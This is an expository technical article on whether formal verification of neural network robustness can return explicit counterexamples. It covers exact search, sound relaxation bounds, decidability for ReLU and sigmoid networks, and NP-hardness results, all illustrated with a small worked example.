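# Can formal verification of neural network robustness produce explicit counterexamples?

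## What does it mean to verify robustness, and what counts as a counterexample?

Formal verification of neural network robustness uses mathematical proof to decide whether small changes to an input can make a trained network give a wrong answer. It covers every input in a continuous region at once, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a slight change in each pixel, whereas ordinary testing tries inputs one at a time. The program that does this, called a verifier, may produce a proof that no input in the region causes a wrong answer, or a specific input that does, which researchers call a counterexample or an adversarial example.

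Exact verification methods can produce an explicit counterexample when one exists, within limits set by theory, computing time and computer arithmetic. Methods that only compute sound bounds cannot, because they either prove robustness or reach no verdict.

Interest in the problem grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for very small changes to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They found such changes for every image they tried on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. In one set of altered photographs, the network labeled every image "ostrich". They called the altered images "adversarial examples", though the idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples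 against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters back to 2004.

Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, until the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes optimised to cause errors were about one sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero. So a network can pass thousands of random checks around an image and still fail on an input very close to it.

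### The region and the margin

Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Let x₀ be a known input and y its correct class. The perturbation region is the set of inputs under test. It is usually the "ℓ∞ ball" of radius ε, which contains every x whose coordinates are each within a chosen distance ε of the corresponding coordinate of x₀. For images, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also requires pixel values to stay in their valid range, so a black pixel cannot become darker.

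The margin h(x) is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class:

h(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), over all classes i other than y

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of verification as proving that h(x) > 0 for every x in the region. This property fails exactly when some x in the region has h(x) ≤ 0, and any such x is a counterexample.

Papers differ on the details of this definition. Zhou and colleagues count a tie, h(x) = 0, as a failure, while Tjeng and colleagues require another class to score strictly higher, so two tools can disagree about a point exactly on the decision boundary. Papers also differ on what "correct" means. Zhou and colleagues take y from the dataset's label, whereas Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the class that the network itself assigns to x₀. If the network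 misclassifies x₀, then x₀ is its own counterexample under the first definition, while the second only requires the network's answer to stay constant across the region.

The verdict is also local, meaning that it applies to one input and one radius. Some tools instead report the distance to the nearest failing input, which is close to what Szegedy and colleagues sought. The two tasks are nearly the same, since a program that can decide robustness for any given ε can approximate that distance by binary search.

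### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The centre of the region is (0, 0), so ε = 1. The network uses the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Its margin is

h(x₁, x₂) = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where c is a fixed constant. One can read this as a two-class classifier in which the correct class always scores c and the wrong class scores the sum of the two ReLUs.

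How low can the margin go? Each ReLU is either on (positive input) or off, which leaves four cases:

- If both are on, they add up to (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is on, the total is x₁ + x₂, again at most 2.
- If only the second is on, the total is x₁ − x₂, at most 2.
- If both are off, the total is 0.

The ReLUs therefore never subtract more than 2. They subtract exactly 2 along the whole edge x₁ = 1, including at (1, 0), so the true minimum of the margin is c − 2. The network is robust with c = 2.5, since the margin never falls below 0.5, but not with c = 1.5, since the margin at (1, 0) is −0.5. With c = 1.5, the point (0.75, 0) is one of the borderline cases because its margin is exactly zero.

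### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier can answer "robust", "counterexample", or "unknown". In the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Under this scoring, a tool that can't establish either result does better to return "unknown" than to guess.

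In VNN-LIB, the standard language for posing these problems, a robustness query describes a counterexample. The solver either proves the description unsatisfiable, which means that the network is robust, or returns an input that satisfies it (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). This is why the literature often uses "UNSAT" for robust and "SAT" for a counterexample, the reverse of what newcomers tend to expect.

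A verifier is sound if it never reports "robust" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently, which can mislead readers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition of soundness, under which a sound algorithm produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the network is robust in the given region. By that definition, a heuristic attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, though it is not sound.

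Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a solver that overestimates the set of possible outputs may return "violated" even when the property holds. A "violated" result without a concrete input is therefore not a counterexample in the sense used above.

### What each kind of method can return

A gradient attack is a heuristic search for a counterexample. The gradient of a network's error with respect to its input gives the direction in which a small change does the most damage, and the attack moves the input that way. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as a repeated update:

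xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL) )

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each coordinate, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the perturbation region if the step leaves it. Users commonly run the attack from many random starting points and keep the worst result.

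The small network with c = 1.5 shows how a gradient attack can fail on a network that is not robust. From most starting points the gradient leads to the right-hand edge, where the margin is −0.5, and the attack succeeds after enough steps. But in the triangle on the left, where x₁ is less than −|x₂|, both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. That triangle makes up a quarter of the square, so an attack from a single random start fails one time in four. A few restarts solve the problem in two dimensions, but on real networks nobody knows in advance how many would be enough.

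Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods seldom miss points with much higher loss, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out isolated ones that such methods cannot reach. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), inferring that a model is robust because an attack failed confuses a failed heuristic search with a statement about all inputs. NIST notes a history of published defences that looked good against weak attacks until stronger ones broke them.

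A sound approximate bound is a number that the margin provably never falls below anywhere in the region. If the bound is positive, the network is robust there. If it is zero or negative, either the margin drops that low somewhere or the bound is loose, and the bound alone is not enough to tell which. For the small network with c = 2.5, a bound of 0.2 would prove robustness, while a bound of −1 would be equally valid but too low to prove it. Neither bound identifies an input to try as a counterexample.

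Exact search splits the problem into cases and settles each one. For ReLU networks this can always succeed in principle, because Bollig (2026) proves in *Verification of Neural Networks* that the question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, but it may take far too long. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries, although raising the limit should produce more answers.

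| Method | Can it prove robustness? | Can it return a counterexample? | When does it end without a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | No | Yes | Whenever it finds no failing input |
| Sound approximate bound | Yes | No | Whenever the bound is zero or less |
| Exact search | Yes | Yes | When time or memory runs out |

Real tools combine these methods. Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers often run a gradient attack first and start the computationally intensive part only if the attack finds nothing. A tool that proves robustness with bounds may therefore still report counterexamples that the attack found.

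### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

Showing that a network is not robust takes much less evidence than showing that it is. To check a counterexample, one confirms that the input lies in the region and runs the network on it once. For the small network with c = 1.5, the whole check is that (1, 0) lies in the square and that 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The check is valid however the point was found, even if the program that found it had bugs. However, computers round numbers, so a point with a margin very close to zero may be a counterexample on one machine but not on another.

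A claim of robustness concerns infinitely many inputs, so running the network on one input at a time can't verify it. Restricting the inputs to a grid hardly helps. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could take only three values, there would be about 10³⁷⁴ images to try. A proof therefore has to deal with whole groups of inputs at once. The four cases above do this for c = 2.5. Together they cover the entire square, and in each case a line of algebra shows that the margin is at least 0.5.

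The proofs that verifiers can produce for larger networks have a similar structure. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes them as trees. Each branching point splits on whether one ReLU is on or off. Each leaf lists multipliers that combine the remaining linear constraints into an evident contradiction, which shows that no counterexample can exist in that case. A separate program, the proof checker, has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that every leaf contains a contradiction.

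Two ReLUs gave four cases, and n ReLUs can give as many as 2ⁿ. Verifiers avoid most of the splitting by showing early on that many ReLUs never change state within the region, but the proofs still tend to be extremely large. Isac and colleagues' best method for removing unneeded steps cut proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, a more complicated proof also requires a more complicated checker, and the verdict is then only as reliable as that checker.

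VNN-COMP's rules for disputes follow from this difference. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers run that input through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and if the violation occurs there, the dispute is settled. There is no comparable test for a "robust" verdict. Zhou and colleagues point out that when one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, the competition has no ready way to tell whether the proof is right.

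## Does a worst-case input always exist, and can it always be computed?

The worst-case input is the point in the perturbation region where the margin is lowest, so the region contains a counterexample exactly when this point is one. A worst-case input exists for every network that verifiers commonly handle. For a ReLU network, an algorithm can always compute it exactly, although every known method can take exponential time. For sigmoid and tanh networks, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every verification query.

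### Why the minimum exists

By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum there. The usual perturbation region is bounded, and it is closed because it includes its edge, where a pixel differs from the original by exactly ε. The margin is continuous because networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations compose continuous functions, and taking the highest rival score preserves continuity. So at least one input in the region has the lowest margin.

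If the region doesn't include its edge, it might have no worst-case input. Take the small two-input network from the previous section, with c = 2, and remove the edge x₁ = 1 from the square. The margin now approaches zero as x₁ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so every remaining input has a positive margin and none has the lowest. An activation function that jumps can cause the same problem. A real computer program's output also jumps, because of rounding, but the program accepts only finitely many inputs, so at least one of them has the lowest margin.

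The theorem gives no method for finding the point, though. For that, the kind of activation function matters.

### Computing it for a ReLU network

For a fixed pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that produce this pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each ReLU. If linear inequalities also define the perturbation region, as they do for an ℓ∞ ball, the inputs in the region with a given pattern form a flat-sided shape called a polytope. The region is made up of finitely many of these polytopes.

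On each piece, the correct class's lead over any other class is a linear function, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a vertex. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so it reaches its minimum over the whole region at a vertex of some piece.

In the small network, the two diagonals cut the square into four triangles with five vertices in total. The margin is c at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and c − 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Evaluating these five points is enough to find the minimum over the whole square, which is c − 2.

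A vertex in d dimensions is the solution of d linear equations. If the weights, the biases and the limits of the region are rational, so are the coefficients of those equations, and so is the solution. Every floating-point number is rational, so this applies to any network stored on a computer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that the length of each piece's description is at most polynomial in the length of the network's description, and the fractions obtained by solving for a vertex also have polynomial length.

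This gives a simple algorithm that goes through every on/off pattern, solves one linear program for each pattern and rival class, and keeps the lowest result. It always stops, and it returns an exact worst-case input as well as a verdict.

Bollig proves decidability by a different method, which can also answer other questions, such as whether two ReLU networks agree on every input. The proof translates the network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, which is built from linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Each ReLU with input z and output y becomes the condition "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". The algorithm then represents real numbers as infinite binary strings and builds an automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states, that accepts exactly the strings satisfying the formula. It is easy to check whether the automaton accepts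 any string.

If ε limits the Euclidean distance, the region is round and the worst-case input may have irrational coordinates. For example, the lowest value of x₁ + x₂ on the unit disc is at (−1/√2, −1/√2). The question remains decidable, because the logician Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with addition and multiplication is decidable.

### Three cases for smooth activations

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape between −1 and 1. Networks that use them have no linear pieces, so there is no finite list of vertices to check. An algorithm can still calculate the margin at any rational point to any requested accuracy, which is roughly what mathematicians mean by a computable function. Let m be the minimum margin over the region, and suppose the region is a box with positive width in every direction.

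- If m < 0, trying rational points works. By continuity, the margin stays negative throughout some small patch of the region next to the worst-case input, and that patch contains rational points. A program that keeps adding new points, and returns to old ones with greater accuracy, eventually reaches one whose margin is provably below zero.
- If m > 0, refining bounds works. The program cuts the region into small boxes and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, and at some finite stage all of them are positive.
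- If m = 0, both procedures can run for ever. No point has a negative margin, and the lower bounds may approach zero from below without ever becoming positive. At the worst-case input itself, the program would compute 0.000… to more and more digits, and no number of zeros proves that the rest are zero too.

A program that alternates between the two procedures therefore settles every query except, possibly, those with a minimum of exactly zero. Changing whether a minimum of zero counts as a failure does not help, because the program still has to determine that the minimum is exactly zero.

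Exact ties should be rare. The minimum cannot rise as ε grows, and it typically passes through zero at a single radius, the distance to the nearest failing input. A developer who picks a round number for ε has no reason to expect it to equal that distance exactly. But a minimum close to zero can take very long to resolve, and the developer can't tell whether a running query needs another hour or will never finish.

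Allowing a small tolerance removes the problem, and δ-decidability formalizes this idea. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), a study of systems controlled by neural networks, explains it as relaxing all constraints by a rational number δ, which makes the problem decidable. For robustness, the algorithm has to establish either that the margin is positive everywhere or that it is at most δ somewhere. When the minimum margin m lies between 0 and δ, both are true and either answer is acceptable. It is then enough to estimate m to within δ/3. An estimate above δ/3 means that m is positive, and any other estimate means that m is at most 2δ/3.

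Ivanov and colleagues show that the question of which outputs a sigmoid network can reach is δ-decidable at any depth. However, a reported point may be a near miss with a small positive margin, which is not a counterexample.

### When the value is computable but the location is not

Estimating the lowest value can be easier than finding where it occurs. In 1959 the logician Ernst Specker constructed a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose maximum occurs only at uncomputable points. An algorithm can calculate the maximum to any accuracy and find inputs whose values are as close to it as desired, but no algorithm can generate the digits of an input that attains it. Negating the function gives the same result for a minimum.

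Whether this can happen in a network depends on the activation function. It cannot happen in a ReLU network with rational weights, which has a worst-case input at a rational vertex. It can happen if any computable activation function is allowed, since a single neuron could use Specker's function. With one input, a margin built from sigmoid or tanh differs from Specker's function because, for each rival class, it is either constant on the interval or has only finitely many lowest points. An algorithm can approximate any of those points as closely as needed.

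The result also doesn't rule out finding a counterexample when m < 0, because a rational point near the worst-case input fails too, and a search through the rational points eventually reaches one.

### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's exponential problem

Whether an algorithm can always recognise an exact zero in a sigmoid network depends partly on properties of the number e. For a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin c − σ(x), where c is rational, the minimum is at x = 1 and equals c − e/(1 + e). This could be zero only if e were rational. Since e is irrational, the minimum is never exactly zero. Deeper networks put exponentials inside other exponentials, and the facts needed to rule out an exact zero become much harder to prove.

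The general question is Tarski's exponential function problem, which dates from the 1950s. Tarski's algorithm decides statements about real numbers that use addition and multiplication. The problem is whether an algorithm can also decide statements that use the function eˣ as well.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that this problem is equivalent to verifying networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, an uncommon activation function defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). "Equivalent" means that an algorithm for either problem would yield an algorithm for the other.

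Rewriting the network turns an algorithm for Tarski's problem into a verifier. For example, the condition y = σ(x) becomes y · (eˣ + 1) = eˣ, and similar equations replace tanh and NLReLU. This works for a network that uses any of the four functions.

Getting an algorithm for Tarski's problem from a verifier takes more work, because one has to rebuild logarithms and multiplication out of activation functions. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues use the identity

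σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. Logarithms then give multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. An earlier theorem by the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie completes the argument. It reduces Tarski's problem to statements about a tamer function, exp(1/(1 + x²)), which these ingredients can express.

The equivalence depends on NLReLU, so the proof does not cover networks that use only sigmoid, or only sigmoid and tanh. Verifying those is no harder than Tarski's problem but might be easier. Isac and colleagues list removing NLReLU as future work. Their theorem also concerns general queries, which can combine any linear conditions on inputs and outputs, while local robustness is a narrower question. The result therefore does not show that robustness is undecidable for sigmoid networks, and nobody has proved that it is.

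Most hopes for a positive answer rest on Schanuel's conjecture. As nLab's *Schanuel's conjecture* formulates it, if z₁, …, zₙ are complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, then the field generated by z₁, …, zₙ and their exponentials has transcendence degree at least n. This means that at least n of those 2n numbers satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, either alone or together. The case n = 1 and z₁ = 1 implies that e is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any such polynomial, which is more than the one-neuron example needed. The case z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e would imply that e and eᵉ satisfy no polynomial equation together, which is relevant because deep sigmoid networks produce nested exponentials like eᵉ.

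If the conjecture is true, Tarski's exponential problem is decidable, and so is verification for all four activation functions. Roughly, two exponential expressions would then be exactly equal only for algebraic reasons, which an algorithm can look for. Number theorists generally expect the conjecture to be true but very hard to prove.

Both problems appear to have remained open through late 2026. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes the decidability of the real numbers with exponentiation as a conjecture, and *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (October 2026) relies on Schanuel's conjecture to prove its result.

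For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without using the conjecture. They replace the exponentials of the inputs with new variables, which leaves only polynomial conditions. But their theorem requires the exponentials of the biases, and of the suitably scaled limits of the input box, to be rational. A network stored on a computer almost never meets this condition, though they call their assumptions mild. The network's biases and limits are rational, and by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, e raised to a nonzero rational power is never rational.

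However, this gap is easy to close if the biases and limits are rational. All the troublesome constants are then whole-number powers of e^(1/D) for some whole number D, and Tarski's method reduces the question to finding the signs of polynomials at e^(1/D). Because that number is transcendental, each of these polynomials is zero there only if it is zero everywhere, so we can find every sign by computing enough digits.

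### Why finding a counterexample is NP-complete

Whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is decidable, but deciding it can take too long, because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

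A counterexample is easy to check because one of the failing inputs is a vertex with reasonably short rational coordinates, so a program can run the network on it in exact arithmetic. The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true.

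Bollig builds the network from two small gadgets. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause whose three terms have the values l₁, l₂ and l₃, the quantity ReLU(1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃) is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. (A negated variable has the value 1 − x.) The other gadget prevents cheating with in-between values such as ½. For x between 0 and 1, the quantity

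d(x) = ½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x)

is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it vanishes only at those two values.

Bollig's version gives these tests separate outputs, but they also fit into a single margin. Let every input range from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½). For a formula with k clauses, define

h(x) = (sum of ReLU(1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃) over all clauses) + 3k · (sum of d(xᵢ) over all variables) − ½

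Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never increases h, because the penalty that disappears is at least as large as any increase in the clause terms. The minimum of h is therefore the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false, minus ½. If the formula is satisfiable, the minimum is −½, and otherwise it is at least ½. One of Bollig's examples is

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

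The margin is 17.5 at the centre of the region, so the network looks very safe there. The margin is −½ at the corner (1, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies all three clauses. A verifier that always found such corners quickly would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Exact ties don't cause this difficulty, since the margin is never zero at a minimum.

Proving robustness means showing that no counterexample exists, which is a coNP-complete problem. Unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof system that a computer can check efficiently. This limit applies to every verifier, whatever its search method, and is consistent with the very large proofs that current tools produce.

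The ReLUs make the problem hard. Bollig notes that if every neuron computed a linear function instead, the problem would reduce to linear programming and could be solved in polynomial time.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard. The minimum of h encodes how many clauses must fail, and estimating that number is NP-hard in general. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation would reveal whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already hard to decide.

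### Few inputs or few neurons

Froese and colleagues show that restricting the network to a few inputs helps less than one might hope. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and a brute-force search through all of them takes roughly that many steps. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the bound is about 10⁴ pieces for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten.

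Froese and colleagues show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm for ReLU verification can keep d, the number of inputs, out of the exponent of n. For any fixed number of layers, two or more, the running time must grow at least like n raised to a constant multiple of d, so brute force is essentially optimal. Their proof encodes the search for a clique, a group of mutually connected points in a graph, in a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the clique. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the standard but unproved assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP.

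Depth is a separate source of hardness. Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard when the number of layers can grow.

In October 2026, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for deep ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons in each hidden layer. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the network's output is monotonic and has few linear pieces. The complexity for two or three neurons per layer is still unknown.

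The hard part of the proof is storing a whole 3-SAT assignment in one real number. Bournez and colleagues write the number in base 4 using only the digits 1 (true) and 3 (false). Binary would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions. For two variables, the valid codes are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The gaps between them let a continuous function change from one digit value to the other. Since the input may be any number between 0 and 1, the network also needs a test for invalid codes. A subnetwork two neurons wide, applied repeatedly, outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables.

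The same construction shows that approximating the minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard at width 4. So limiting a network's width is not enough to make even an approximate worst case easy to find.

### Networks applied over and over

Some systems feed a network's output back in as its next input, as when a network controls a machine step by step. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (November 2026) studied ReLU networks of width 4 that map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones. They proved that applying such a network repeatedly can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the four numbers store the machine's tape and internal state, again with the base-4 digits 1 and 3. A third is working space. The fourth becomes and stays positive if the simulation ever reads an invalid digit.

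The question is whether some starting point in a given box ever leads to a forbidden region, and the answer depends on how many steps are allowed:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At most proportional to the length of the problem's description | NP-complete |
| A number written in binary, so possibly exponentially large | NEXP-complete, which provably requires exponential time |
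| No limit | Undecidable |

In the undecidable case, a search can still find every violation that exists by checking one step, then two, and so on, but no algorithm can confirm in every safe case that no violation will ever occur. This limit does not affect a classifier that processes each image once, because its number of layers is fixed, and verifying a ReLU network of this kind remains decidable.

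Bournez and colleagues also study smooth activations, using the kind of tolerance δ that made verification decidable for sigmoid networks. At width 6, verification with this tolerance is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and the other common activation functions, so the tolerance guarantees that verification can finish but not that it can finish quickly.

### What hardness does not imply about trained networks

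NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size. The networks in these proofs encode logical formulas in their weights, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like them. When some ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout the region, there can be far fewer than 2ⁿ activation patterns to check. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet software solves many very large formulas from industry.

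Training does not guarantee that a network is easy to verify either, and verifiers do time out on trained networks. Bournez and colleagues conclude that, since even narrow networks are hard to verify, the remaining way to make verification fast is to restrict a network's parameters or its dynamics. Training methods that keep most ReLUs stable impose this kind of restriction, but the time they save has to be measured experimentally.

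The hardness of the general problem also does not protect a network from attack. If failing inputs fill a large part of the region, a few gradient steps may find one in less than a second.

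## What do sound approximate bounds prove, and why do they not return a counterexample?

Because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, many tools start with a faster calculation. They replace the network with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. The lowest margin in the relaxation is a sound approximate bound, so the network is proven robust if the bound is positive and may or may not be robust otherwise.

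Running the network on any input x, including a counterexample, gives an upper bound h(x) on the minimum margin m. A sound relaxation instead gives a lower bound B on m.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

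μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The small network from the first section has the margin c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, which gives an interval lower bound of c − 4 on the margin. The true minimum is c − 2. The interval bound is too low because it allows both ReLUs to output 2 at once, but the first outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

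*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a simpler example of lost dependence. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic only shows that the output lies between −1 and 1.

### The triangle relaxation and linear bounds

A tighter relaxation keeps some of the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. Suppose that an unstable ReLU has an input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and an output y. The triangle relaxation replaces y = max(0, z) with three linear inequalities:

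y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The points that satisfy these constraints form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows the two lower sides. The upper side overestimates the ReLU most at z = 0, by −lu/(u − l).

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper side is y ≤ z/2 + 1. This gives

h(x₁, x₂) ≥ c − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = c − 2 − x₁

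The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 1, where it equals c − 3. The x₂ terms correctly cancel, which cannot happen with interval arithmetic.

For a whole network, these inequalities form a linear program. Solving it exactly can be slow, especially if the tool also solves linear programs to find l and u for every neuron. Linear bound propagation is a faster alternative, and CROWN and DeepPoly are its best-known versions. It uses the same upper line but only one lower line, y ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which works backwards from the output:

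1. Write the correct class's lead over one rival as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative. Either choice can only reduce the result.
3. Substitute the formula for the previous linear layer, collect terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

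The result is a single linear function that never exceeds the lead. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, it is easy to minimise:

h(x) ≥ w · x + b ≥ w · x₀ + b − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

If there are several rival classes, the tool repeats the calculation for each and keeps the lowest result. Any slope α between 0 and 1 for the lower line gives a valid bound, so a program can choose the values that give the tightest one. CROWN and DeepPoly adapt α to each neuron's range, whereas earlier methods gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

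Only the upper lines matter in the small network because it subtracts both ReLUs, so linear bound propagation also gives c − 3. In deeper networks, the linear program can give a tighter bound because it keeps both lower sides of every triangle.

### Semidefinite and multi-neuron relaxations

The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly. A semidefinite relaxation replaces the products in the third condition with new variables, arranges them in a matrix, and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products would be. This keeps some information about how neurons in the same layer vary together.

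For the small network, let s = y₁ + y₂ and d = y₁ − y₂. Adding the two quadratic equations gives s² + d² = 2x₁s + 2x₂d. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, (|s| − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2, so s is at most 1 + √2. The semidefinite relaxation attains this value, so its bound on the margin is c − 1 − √2, or about c − 2.41. However, semidefinite programs take much longer to solve than linear programs of similar size. Salman and colleagues also note that the triangle relaxation is sometimes tighter, for example when a layer has only one neuron.

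Multi-neuron relaxations add linear constraints that involve several ReLUs at once. In the small network, y₁ + y₂ equals 2 at both right-hand corners of the square and 0 at both left-hand corners. The sum is a convex function, so it lies on or below the flat surface through those four values, which means that

y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

The two triangles alone imply only y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. Adding the joint constraint gives the exact bound, c − 2. On larger networks, computing such constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore proposes computing them only for a small subset selected by a heuristic.

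| Method | Lower bound on the margin | c = 3.5 (robust) | c = 2.5 (robust) | c = 1.5 (not robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | c − 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Triangle or linear | c − 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Semidefinite | about c − 2.41 | 1.09 | 0.09 | −0.91 |
| Multi-neuron | c − 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

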